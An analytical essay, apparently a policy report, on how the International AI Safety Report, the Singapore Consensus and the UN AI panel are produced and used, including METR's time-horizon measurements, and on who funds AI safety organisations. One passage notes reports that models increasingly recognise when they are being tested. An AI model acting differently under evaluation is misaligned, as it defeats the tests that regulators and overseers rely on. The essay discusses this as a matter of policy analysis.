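The governments at the Bletchley summit initiated the report in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to the UK government. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair was to pick the writers, set the scope and decide the final wording. Each country at Bletchley could nominate one adviser, as could the UN, and the advisers were to meet at least twice to comment on drafts. The chair would settle disagreements, and an adviser who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. The second edition works in much the same way. Bengio has ultimate responsibility, the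 writers had full discretion over the content, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback.

Britain's AI Safety Institute said the International AI Safety Report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the climate panel gives governments far more power. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the climate panel's sharpest problem of independence. No government can veto a sentence in the AI report. This makes the work faster and protects the text from interference by diplomats, but governments can also more easily ignore a text they never approved.

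The second edition's secretariat consisted of nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates comments and advises the chair on making the text suitable for officials. British civil servants therefore have no vote on the wording but can influence it, although nothing in the published text suggests they have slanted it.

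The "over 100 experts" often cited for the report include its advisers. A little over 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Outside specialists read early drafts. The nominees, 18 companies, about 30 civil-society organisations and a group of senior researchers then reviewed a full draft. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the civil-society organisations included AI Safety Asia and The Future Society. The writers decided which comments to accept, and readers can't tell from the finished text which changes a company asked for.

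The nominees listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025 include officials, professors and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony. Nominees also have a duty to promote the findings in their own countries. The United States was on that list, represented by a Commerce Department lawyer, but unlike China it is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, count 29 governments behind the report, which matches the number of countries named in that edition. Only three of them, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, are in Southeast Asia.

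### What changed between the editions

The 2025 edition ran to nearly 300 pages. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique published two months later, objected that the report's section on reducing risk dealt mainly with technical methods. The report's writers had warned that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The critics agreed but were not surprised, since technical measures are not usually meant to deal with context. For example, a medical chatbot may be safe where a doctor checks its answers and dangerous where nobody does, and a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

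For the second edition, the writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which arise with the most capable systems. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. This let them concentrate on the risks that scientists understand least, but an official dealing mainly with a biased welfare algorithm now has to look elsewhere. They also added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, prepared with the OECD, which range from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each section opens with a box of key information and identifies gaps in the evidence.

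Two shorter "Key Updates" appeared between the two editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), explained in October 2025 that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year. It covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

### One finding on its way to an official

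To make a technical result usable, a writer has to choose a unit that non-experts understand, leave out most of the conditions, and describe the remaining uncertainty, and any of these choices can mislead. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states in its key developments that AI agents can "reliably" do some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

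METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method behind this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took a person seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names. One of the hardest, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took eight hours.
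2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded how often it succeeded.
4. They fitted a curve linking a model's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that a person needs: *p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)). The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the model's "50 per cent time horizon".

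For OpenAI's o3 model, *h* was about 110 minutes. On the fitted curves, the horizon for an 80 per cent chance of success was four to six times shorter, which means 18 to 28 minutes for o3. The half-hour figure in the 2026 edition is slightly higher, probably because it also reflects results for newer models.

The finding appears in several places in the 2026 edition, with fewer details towards the front.

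| Where | Length of task | Success rate | Conditions and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 110 minutes (o3) | 50% | Margins of error, worse results on "messy" tasks, large differences between groups of people timed |
| Technical supplement | 2.5 hours; 20–30 minutes | 50%; 80% | Weakness in decisions about software design |
| Section on capabilities by 2030 | 30 minutes | About 80% | Well-specified software tasks, less messy than real work |
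| Section on current capabilities | Just over 2 hours; 25 minutes | 50%; 80% | Long or complex tasks still beyond reliable automation |
| Key developments | About half an hour | "Reliably" | "Some tasks" |
| Executive summary | None | None | Progress described as rapid but uneven |

Expressing the result as human working time is useful because a minister can picture half an hour of a programmer's work much more easily than a benchmark score. Omitting the success rate is more serious. If each result were independent, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would finish five such tasks in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which few officials would call reliable. The writers note, in the section on 2030, that 80 per cent is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

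Simplification can also introduce errors. According to the technical supplement, models that succeed on half of 2.5-hour tasks succeed on less than 25 per cent of four-hour tasks. But the curve that Kwa and colleagues used gives about 40 per cent for four-hour tasks when it is fitted to the supplement's figures for 50 and 80 per cent success. The lower number may come from raw results on a few long tasks, but the supplement does not explain it.

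The 2026 edition also leaves out some of the uncertainty about the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 2026 edition rounds this to seven months and omits the interval. It also omits the doubling time for 2024 models alone, which was 143 days, a sign that progress had become faster. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025, the slower rate leads to tasks of about eight working days by the end of 2029, and the faster one to tasks of about three and a half working months. Omitting the faster rate was defensible because Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on so few models, but an official planning for 2030 would still have wanted to know about it.

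Real work is often messy, with incomplete information or limited resources, and models did worse on METR's messier tasks. The 2026 edition includes a version of this warning but omits the finding that models were improving on messier tasks at a similar rate. That finding makes the warning a weaker reason to expect progress to stall.

Another omitted caveat is that the length of a task depends on who does it. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor half an hour might therefore take an experienced member of staff only two to six minutes. A ministry considering whether an AI agent could replace its own programmers would need to know which group the time estimate was based on.

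### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Biological weapons are a hard case for regulators. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. A regulator who insisted on proof of the danger might have had to wait for an attack. However, stopping models from answering advanced biology questions would have hindered legitimate research, possibly for little benefit, because nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back.

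Governments can reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions such "if-then" commitments in a foreword to the 2026 edition. For example, a regulator might require a developer to add safeguards if its model passes a certain test. This approach depends on the test being reliable, and the 2026 edition reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

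The 2024 rules bar the report from making policy recommendations. A practical reason is that advisers from China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia can agree much more easily on what an experiment found than on what law should follow from it. The arrangement also resembles Pielke's "honest broker".

The report cannot be completely neutral, however, because someone has to decide which risks to include, and ministers will probably pay more attention to those. The section on 2030 also calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is mild advice. Bengio, the chair, has final say over the text and has also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views, but a minister who opposes red lines may still doubt its neutrality.

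### What the Delhi reception added

Officials who read the report still have to work out what it means for their own country. Regional organisations could help with this. AI Safety Asia had a chance to do so on 18 February 2026, when it co-hosted a launch reception at the Canadian High Commission in Delhi with the High Commission, the AI Security Institute and Mila. Bengio spoke, supported by the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl and Stephen Clare.

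The report was already public, so the reception's value lay in letting guests question its writers and meet one another. AI Safety Asia's press release does not name any official who attended or describe any question from the audience, so it is hard to judge how much of this happened.

A regional body can find out which general results hold locally. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture. A regional body can also reach governments that have no adviser on the report, which include most of those in Southeast Asia. AI Safety Asia was well placed to do both because it had reviewed the draft and one of its advisers, Hammam Riza, was Indonesia's nominee in 2025.

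AI Safety Asia's press release adds little local detail. It summarises the global findings and argues that Asian countries should build rules suited to their own institutions. It also gives only one side of the evidence dilemma, warning that waiting for perfect data could leave societies exposed but not mentioning the danger of acting too early. It then describes the choice as "unmanaged acceleration and accountable progress". An advocate may reasonably take that position, but the International AI Safety Report presents a harder choice.

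There is more evidence that governments distribute the report than that they act on it. Australia's industry department, for instance, has a page summarising the findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and naming the Australian nominee and reviewers. The report may also have influenced which risks governments discuss. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a dialogue in July 2026 thought international forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of this report and the UN panel's. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is the impressions of people who follow such reports closely.

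### Singapore's research agenda

The Singapore Consensus answers a narrower question: which technical problems should AI safety researchers work on? Singapore's government had experts draw up the first version at its scientific exchange in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes its three areas:

- risk assessment, which includes measuring how likely and how severe a harm would be;
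- development, meaning how to specify, build and check a system that behaves as intended;
- control, meaning how to monitor a system in use and intervene when something goes wrong.

The experts grouped problems they considered important into these areas, but did not rank them or decide, for example, whether a better test matters more than a better off-switch. Leaving out a ranking makes agreement easier, but it is less helpful to a ministry that can fund only one project.

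Non-profits have a larger role in writing this document than in writing the International AI Safety Report. For the second version, published in July 2026, Singapore's authority shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia. The steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Brian Tse of Concordia and Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's authority. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and similar work. The committee and all the conference participants then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to reflect points of broad agreement.

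The participants came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. The participant list includes no American officials. Supheakmungkol Sarin of AI Safety Asia and both founders of AI Safety Connect took part. Taking part gives small organisations a more direct way to influence a text than hosting a reception after its publication.

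The second version added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also added a guide for officials that sorts the research by policy problem and explains technical terms in brackets. In the entry on child safety, Casper and Mindermann report that the science of preventing AI-generated abuse images is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A ministry could conclude that it should spend less on new research and more on standards, although the authors say they did not write a policy document.

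The text also cites the paper by Kwa and colleagues as an example of a popular benchmark, without giving any of its numbers, and explains that such tests often overstate what agents can do reliably in real work. This suits its readers, because someone deciding which research to fund needs to know where the measurements are weak more than how long a task a particular model could complete last year.

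Singapore has made the clearest documented use of the 2025 text, building a second conference and a second edition on it. Its officials also hoped that ASEAN members would use the text as a common language for research and regulation. There is no public sign so far that another government has changed its research budget because of it.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger claim to represent the world. The secretary-general shortlisted its 40 members, who serve as individuals, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

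Governments had argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel, and a bigger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. A panel that governments help to steer is more likely to answer their questions, but its critics will find it easier to dismiss the answers as political.

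The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. It covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety, so it includes much of what the International AI Safety Report dropped. Like that report, it makes no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. A full report is due in 2027.

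The United Nations (2026) also describes an evidence problem, in which the evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act. Like AI Safety Asia's press release, it omits the risk of acting too early. Perhaps each organisation was only trying to be brief, but both shortened the dilemma in a way that favours acting urgently.

METR's finding also appears in the panel's report. Tanner and colleagues summarise it as a doubling every four to seven months in the software tasks that agents can handle. The range is more informative than the single figure of seven months because it lets officials see that the pace is uncertain and may be faster.

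Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for using this kind of evidence. They argue that the panel warned about companies assessing the safety of their own products, yet relied on benchmark scores and forecasts produced by developers or people close to them. The objection is stronger for companies' own scores than for METR's estimate, since METR does not build the models it tests. They also complain that the report smooths over disagreements. It states that no member endorses every point but does not identify the disputed ones. Under the rules for the first International AI Safety Report, a dissenting adviser could at least have asked for a footnote. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

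The panel presented its findings to governments at the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the report had helped the UN consider safety and security as well as capacity-building. No government has yet publicly linked a particular law or budget to the report, though it is only five months old.

Agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people worked on several of them. Bengio chairs or co-chairs two and helps steer the third. Stephen Casper wrote for the International AI Safety Report and was a lead writer of the second Singapore Consensus. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), was also India's nominee to the International AI Safety Report. Mila, which supplies part of that report's secretariat, says several members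 of its community also contributed to the UN report. Shared authors help keep the texts consistent, but they may overlook the same things in each one.

### When the findings go out of date

The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, so parts of it were becoming outdated by the time of the Delhi reception. An official who started from the supplement's 2.5 hours and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected the best models to have a 50 per cent horizon of about eight hours by late November 2026. That month METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A table in the 2026 edition lists independent multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so for some software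 projects that entry was out of date within ten months.

The measuring method also had trouble keeping up. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October economic study, follows METR in excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that human working time is generally a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The half-hour figure is at the upper end of that range. An official updating that figure therefore needs to check how METR now measures horizons, as well as the latest number.

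Some conclusions still hold after the numbers are out of date. A success rate of 80 per cent will still be too low for many jobs next year, and officials will still need to ask whose working time a test is based on. The Key Updates are a sensible remedy for figures that change quickly, and the UN panel plans short briefs on single topics between its annual reports. The climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review that a text finished in a few months cannot have.

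The Carnegie Endowment (2024) anticipated this conflict. Including more countries and groups builds political support but slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. Carnegie therefore recommended several complementary reports instead of a single all-purpose one. Governments now have roughly that arrangement, with a narrow scientific review, a research agenda and a broad UN assessment. Its weak point is staffing, because each extra report or update needs time from specialists who are often already working on another one.

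## Who pays, in what legal form, and how independent the organisations are

These organisations need money for specialists' time and officials' travel. Most of their publicly documented funding comes from a few foundations and wealthy individuals, several of whom give because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An official who accepts an invitation from one of these organisations may reasonably want to know who could replace its leaders and who could close it by withdrawing funding.

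### Who can dismiss the leaders

CHAI is part of the University of California, Berkeley. The university can replace Stuart Russell as director, though dismissing him as a professor would be much harder, and no donor can do either. CHAI is not a separate legal entity, so it files no tax return of its own. Berkeley is a public university, so anyone can request its records under California law.

Some of CHAI's support bypasses the university, however. Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), to support CHAI's work, partly by hiring machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire someone to help run it. A small charity can probably hire and buy faster than a state university, but the public-records law does not cover the charity in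 the same way.

IASEAI is an incorporated non-profit with members. In the United States, the board of such a non-profit appoints and dismisses its executives, and members elect the board only if the bylaws allow it. In Delhi, Russell called IASEAI "democratic", according to Digital Watch, but did not explain what its members vote on. Surf Wiki lists three board members, two of whom, Russell and Mark Nitzberg, run the association. If that list is complete, they have a majority on the board that could dismiss them.

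A tax return would help to settle this. American charities must let the public inspect their annual return, Form 990. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows what the form covers: whether members can elect directors, whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy, how much it spent, and what it paid its senior staff. The public version doesn't have to name donors. Impala, a database for fundraisers, lists IASEAI as tax-exempt but has no return for it. A delay of a year or so is normal, since the Partnership signed its return for 2024 in November 2025.

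A new project is often not a separate legal entity. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives the project's money and takes legal responsibility for the project, so the charity's board usually has the final say over who leads it. The sponsor files one return for all its activities, so outsiders usually can't tell what a single project received or spent. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, began in 2023 as a sponsored project of FAR.AI. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it later obtained charitable status and became independent. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new board in a personal capacity. His seat provides continuity but also gives the former sponsor's head a vote on who runs the forum.

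AI Safety Asia's arrangement is less clear. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, lists the DotAsia Foundation as the recipient of a grant for AI Safety Asia (grant record, *DotAsia Foundation*). This looks like fiscal sponsorship, but the record does not give the terms.

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, a term that describes its purpose more than its legal form. The owners of a company, or directors they appoint, can dismiss its chief executive, and a private company generally has no duty to publish its donors or clients. There appears to be no public breakdown of Concordia's income. This is a bigger problem for Concordia than for an organisation that only holds meetings, because Concordia writes risk frameworks with AI developers and readers cannot tell whether any developer is also a paying client.

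### The documented grants

Donors' records are often more informative than recipients' accounts. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that both gives grants and campaigns on AI, has published two grants to IASEAI on separate pages titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025 and 2026). Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for IDAIS. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists another from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who spoke on the ministers' panel in Delhi. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described CHAI's founding grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* and later published a renewal. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* records Open Philanthropy's support for the Safe AI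 Forum.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose and term | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | IASEAI | $1,850,000 | General support | Published February 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | IASEAI | $1,950,000 | General support | Published July 2026 |
| Luminate | DotAsia Foundation, for AI Safety Asia | $110,000 | Project agreement, 12 months | 2025 |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | IDAIS, 12 months | 2025 |
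| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS, 12 months | 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Safe AI Forum | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 | Two grants for work on AI policy | Not given |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launch, five years | August 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Renewal, five years | Amount updated April 2024 |

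The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy list the amounts they recommended, which may differ from what they paid. The publication dates may also differ from the years they made the awards.

A recipient of general support can decide how to spend the money. IASEAI could use it for a conference, salaries or work on red lines. Luminate's grant to AI Safety Asia is a "Project Agreement", which probably gives AI Safety Asia less freedom.

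### How much comes from the largest donor

IASEAI seems to depend heavily on one donor. Impala records two grants to it in 2024, from the Future of Life Institute and BERI, with a median of $875,000. Since the median of two numbers is their average, the grants totalled about $1.75 million. The larger one exceeded $1.5 million, or at least 86 per cent of the total. Impala's records do not show which donor gave it, though the Future of Life Institute is more likely. In February 2025 the institute published an award of $1.85 million, which is more than both grants together, so either it paid that award over more than one year or these were separate grants. The calculation leaves out any income that Impala did not record, such as gifts from individuals.

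CHAI's two large grants, the two grants through BERI and a smaller Open Philanthropy grant of $200,000 for student and postdoctoral research add up to about $19.5 million. Without separate accounts for the centre, nobody outside the university can calculate what share of its income this represents. The donor's renewal grant was more than twice the size of its founding grant.

The Safe AI Forum's documented funding comes from a more mixed group of donors. Of the roughly $2.1 million in the table, Open Philanthropy gave 55 per cent, Tallinn 24 per cent and Packard 21 per cent. Longterm Wiki also lists $580,000 for 2024 without identifying the donor. If none of that came from Open Philanthropy, its share falls to 43 per cent.

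These shares are not unusual in AI safety. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a funding profile drawn from tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to that American non-profit in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $9.2 million (71 per cent) of it. The couple are also Open Philanthropy's main funders.

### How Manifund funds a project in public

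Foundations usually decide in private. Manifund, where AI Safety Asia found its money for Delhi, makes most of the process public.

1. The applicant posts a proposal with a minimum budget, a higher goal and a closing date. For its Delhi project, AI Safety Asia set a deadline of 13 February 2026, four days before the session.
2. Anyone can comment on the proposal or offer money. An offer is a pledge. The page for Mutung'a, a researcher seeking $7,500 to study competition in AI, tells donors that they will get their money back if the project misses its minimum or Manifund does not approve it.
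3. The applicant signs a grant agreement.
4. Manifund checks that the project is eligible. It accepts registered charities and individuals, and some companies, but does not allow donations to political campaigns. Manifund can veto any grant, though it strongly defers to the judgement of the "regrantors" it works with.
5. It pays the recipient.

Manifund gives experts called regrantors a budget of at least $100,000 each. They can award grants without a committee, and Manifund publishes their names and reasons on its site. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for regranting in 2025 when it announced its first ten regrantors, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and METR. The money can reach a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. Regrantors can fund their own projects, although Manifund examines those more closely.

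Openness makes funding decisions easier to criticise, but it does not mean that more people make them. A single offer met AI Safety Asia's whole funding goal. *SEA Observatory*, Shi Hao Lee's proposal for an online guide to AI policy in Southeast Asia, raised nothing, although AI Safety Asia now runs an observatory with much the same purpose. The proposal may have been weaker, or no donor may have known the applicant. Manifund encourages regrantors to make "local" grants, meaning those within their own networks, which may not include a newcomer in Jakarta. It also wants wide geographical coverage, and gives the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London and China as examples.

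Manifund also recommends that donors use other funders for grants that shouldn't be made public. That could exclude some diplomatic work, because a ministry might not want to be named in a public proposal before it has agreed to anything.

### What a twelve-month grant allows

Manifund says larger, slower funders are better suited to an organisation's yearly planning, but some of their grants also last only a year. If a director with a 12-month grant needs three months to recruit someone, the job can last only nine months, and the new employee will probably start looking for another one well before the end. The organisation can hire a contractor to run an event on those terms, but it will have more trouble attracting an experienced diplomat or a technical specialist whom AI companies also want to hire.

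Governments can take longer to act than a grant lasts. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a regional AI safety network in January 2025 but did not announce where its secretariat would be until a year later. An intermediary helping to design the network on a 12-month grant that began with the endorsement would have needed new funding before there was a secretariat to advise.

For Delhi, AI Safety Asia planned either to coordinate the partners carrying out any resulting proposals or to hand the work to whoever was best placed to do it. Handing over the work is sensible for an organisation unsure of its income, but it passes some of the risk to the ministry, which may have spent months working with people who then leave. Before lending the organiser staff, a prudent official would ask how long its funding will last.

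A renewed grant can also be smaller. Packard's second grant for IDAIS was half the size of the first, although the forum could use it for core costs. CHAI had much more security because its grants ran for five years, long enough to support a doctoral student through most of a degree. Reserves also provide security. They allowed the Partnership on AI to spend $1.5 million more than it received in 2023 without closing, and at the end of 2024 it had net assets of $7.2 million, about ten months of spending.

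### Do a few donors decide which experts officials meet?

Critics say that donors worried about catastrophe have paid for a community of like-minded people and then helped it reach governments. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. It describes a student who joins a campus group, reads books and online forums about the future of AI, takes a job at a technology company, and later realises that the same community is influencing policymakers. The paper examines four activities that hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas continue to reach public debate.

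In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, funded many organisations and projects in the AI safety community. The fund dissolved when the business collapsed, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues call it an epistemic community, which they define more loosely than Haas does, by shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

Their study is better evidence about the community than about what officials do. They did not set out to compare the community with researchers who work on AI's present harms, so readers cannot tell how far those researchers also depend on donors, forums and shared beliefs. To show that donors decide whom officials meet, someone would have to compare ministries' meeting records with lists of grants.

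Others have since made this argument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues' view that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. CHAI is a partial exception to the first criticism because it is inside a university, though an outside donor paid for its launch. Open Philanthropy said at the time that an academic centre could help establish AI safety research as a field.

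The best-known coverage of the subject dates from October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would direct attention towards distant catastrophes. The Biden administration left office in January 2025, and its successor has rejected global rules for AI. The fellows' unusually close access to government did not secure the policies that critics expected them to promote.

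Grant lists offer more recent evidence of concentration. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sets out $34.33 million in recommended grants, all from Tallinn. They include:

- $336,000 for The Future Society, which co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines;
- $311,000 for Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the latest IDAIS meeting;
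- $548,000 for METR, whose measurements appear in the International AI Safety Report, with most of the money conditional on matching gifts.

Tallinn had also supported IDAIS the year before. An official could meet the scientists, hear from the campaigners and read the testers' results without knowing that one person had given money to all three groups. Officials should therefore not assume that organisations with a common donor reached the same view independently. Sharing a donor does not make any of them wrong, and METR has published its method and other researchers have reanalysed its data.

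Donors have probably had less influence over who counts as an expert. Russell had co-written a standard textbook long before Open Philanthropy supported CHAI, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have Turing Awards. Donors do help such people to be heard. For example, Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book on AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. An equally able researcher with no centre, staff or travel budget is less likely to come to a minister's attention.

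### How good are the replies?

Defenders can say that hardly anyone else was willing to pay. This was a strong reply in 2016, when few governments were interested in AI safety. Britain and Singapore have since put large sums into it, but mostly into research and their own institutes. Small organisations that arrange meetings still rely on philanthropy. *Find funding fast*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes a statement that a few large funds privately distribute most AI safety money. Without these funds, some of the meetings would not happen, and officials would hear more from companies, which can pay for their own representatives.

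Another reply is that donors delegate their decisions. Assessors for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are free to support applications outside the funder's priorities. In 2025, twelve assessors each estimated how much good the first dollars given to each applicant would do and how fast the benefit of extra dollars would fall. Tallinn decided how much to rely on each assessor, software combined the estimates, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. The three assessors in a track concerned with fairness were responsible for $1.8 million, or 5 per cent of the total, while the three in a track on freedom were responsible for $14 million, or 41 per cent. Delegation brought in people with different interests, but the fairness assessors, who might have changed the balance most, had little money to allocate.

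The fund also encourages recipients to find other donors. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money, 28 per cent, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. The amount the recipient must raise depends on the matching rate. To receive $90,000 at a rate of one to one, an organisation must raise another $90,000, so Tallinn provides half of the total. If Tallinn gives three dollars for every outside dollar, the organisation needs to raise only $30,000, and Tallinn provides three quarters.

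Big donors may also be coordinating more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes several grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz jointly. This gives recipients a second source of money, but a project that one set of assessors dislikes could now lose its chance of funding from both donors.

Disclosure is a better defence, and most of the figures above are public because donors chose to publish them. But a grant page rarely shows what the donor said in private, or which ideas the recipient dropped because it expected the donor to dislike them. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* states that the institute has no editorial control over the reporting of one media project, but includes no similar statement in the entry for IASEAI. General support already gives IASEAI freedom over its spending, but the institute could easily add an explicit promise not to interfere with IASEAI's policies.

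AI Safety Asia's grants offer limited evidence on whether donors change what an organisation says. Luminate classifies its grant under "Information Ecosystems", a field closer to disinformation than to extinction risk, while the Delhi grant came from a fund concerned with catastrophe. A few months after the Delhi grant, AI Safety Asia's executive director co-wrote an appeal for UN work on catastrophic risk, a change of emphasis from the organisation's 2025 report. The timing is consistent with donor influence, but AI Safety Asia had already described AI risks in urgent terms in 2025, so the donor may have chosen an organisation that already shared its concern.

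### When the donor also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute gives money but also does its own policy work. Its *Our people* page lists one grants manager and 20 people under policy, including specialists on the UN, the European Union, Britain and military AI. In November 2024, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) set out what the institute wanted from the coming Paris summit, with separate recommendations for the French hosts, China, the United States and the AI safety institutes.

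The institute published its $1.85 million grant to IASEAI five days before the association's first conference opened, also in Paris. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, spoke at the conference, though he is a well-known physicist and AI researcher whom the organisers might have invited anyway. They also gave time to people with quite different concerns, so the programme was not devoted to the donor's cause.

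The connections were closer at AI Safety Connect's session with ministers in Delhi. The institute supported the session, Tallinn was a panellist, and IASEAI, which the institute funds, was a co-host. Anyone who counted the host, the co-host and the panellist as separate voices for AI safety would have overestimated their independence. The organisers named their sponsors at the start, including the Minderoo Foundation, but they could also have mentioned the institute's grant to IASEAI.

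Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Philanthropic and industry money are therefore less separate than IASEAI's ban on corporate gifts suggests, since the ban allows money from a foundation with an AI investor on its board. The slowdown Tallinn calls for would probably hurt an investor in AI companies, so the call is hard to explain as self-interest. But rules that only large companies could afford to follow could benefit such an investor, and an official would want to know about the investments before discussing such rules.

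### Money from companies and governments

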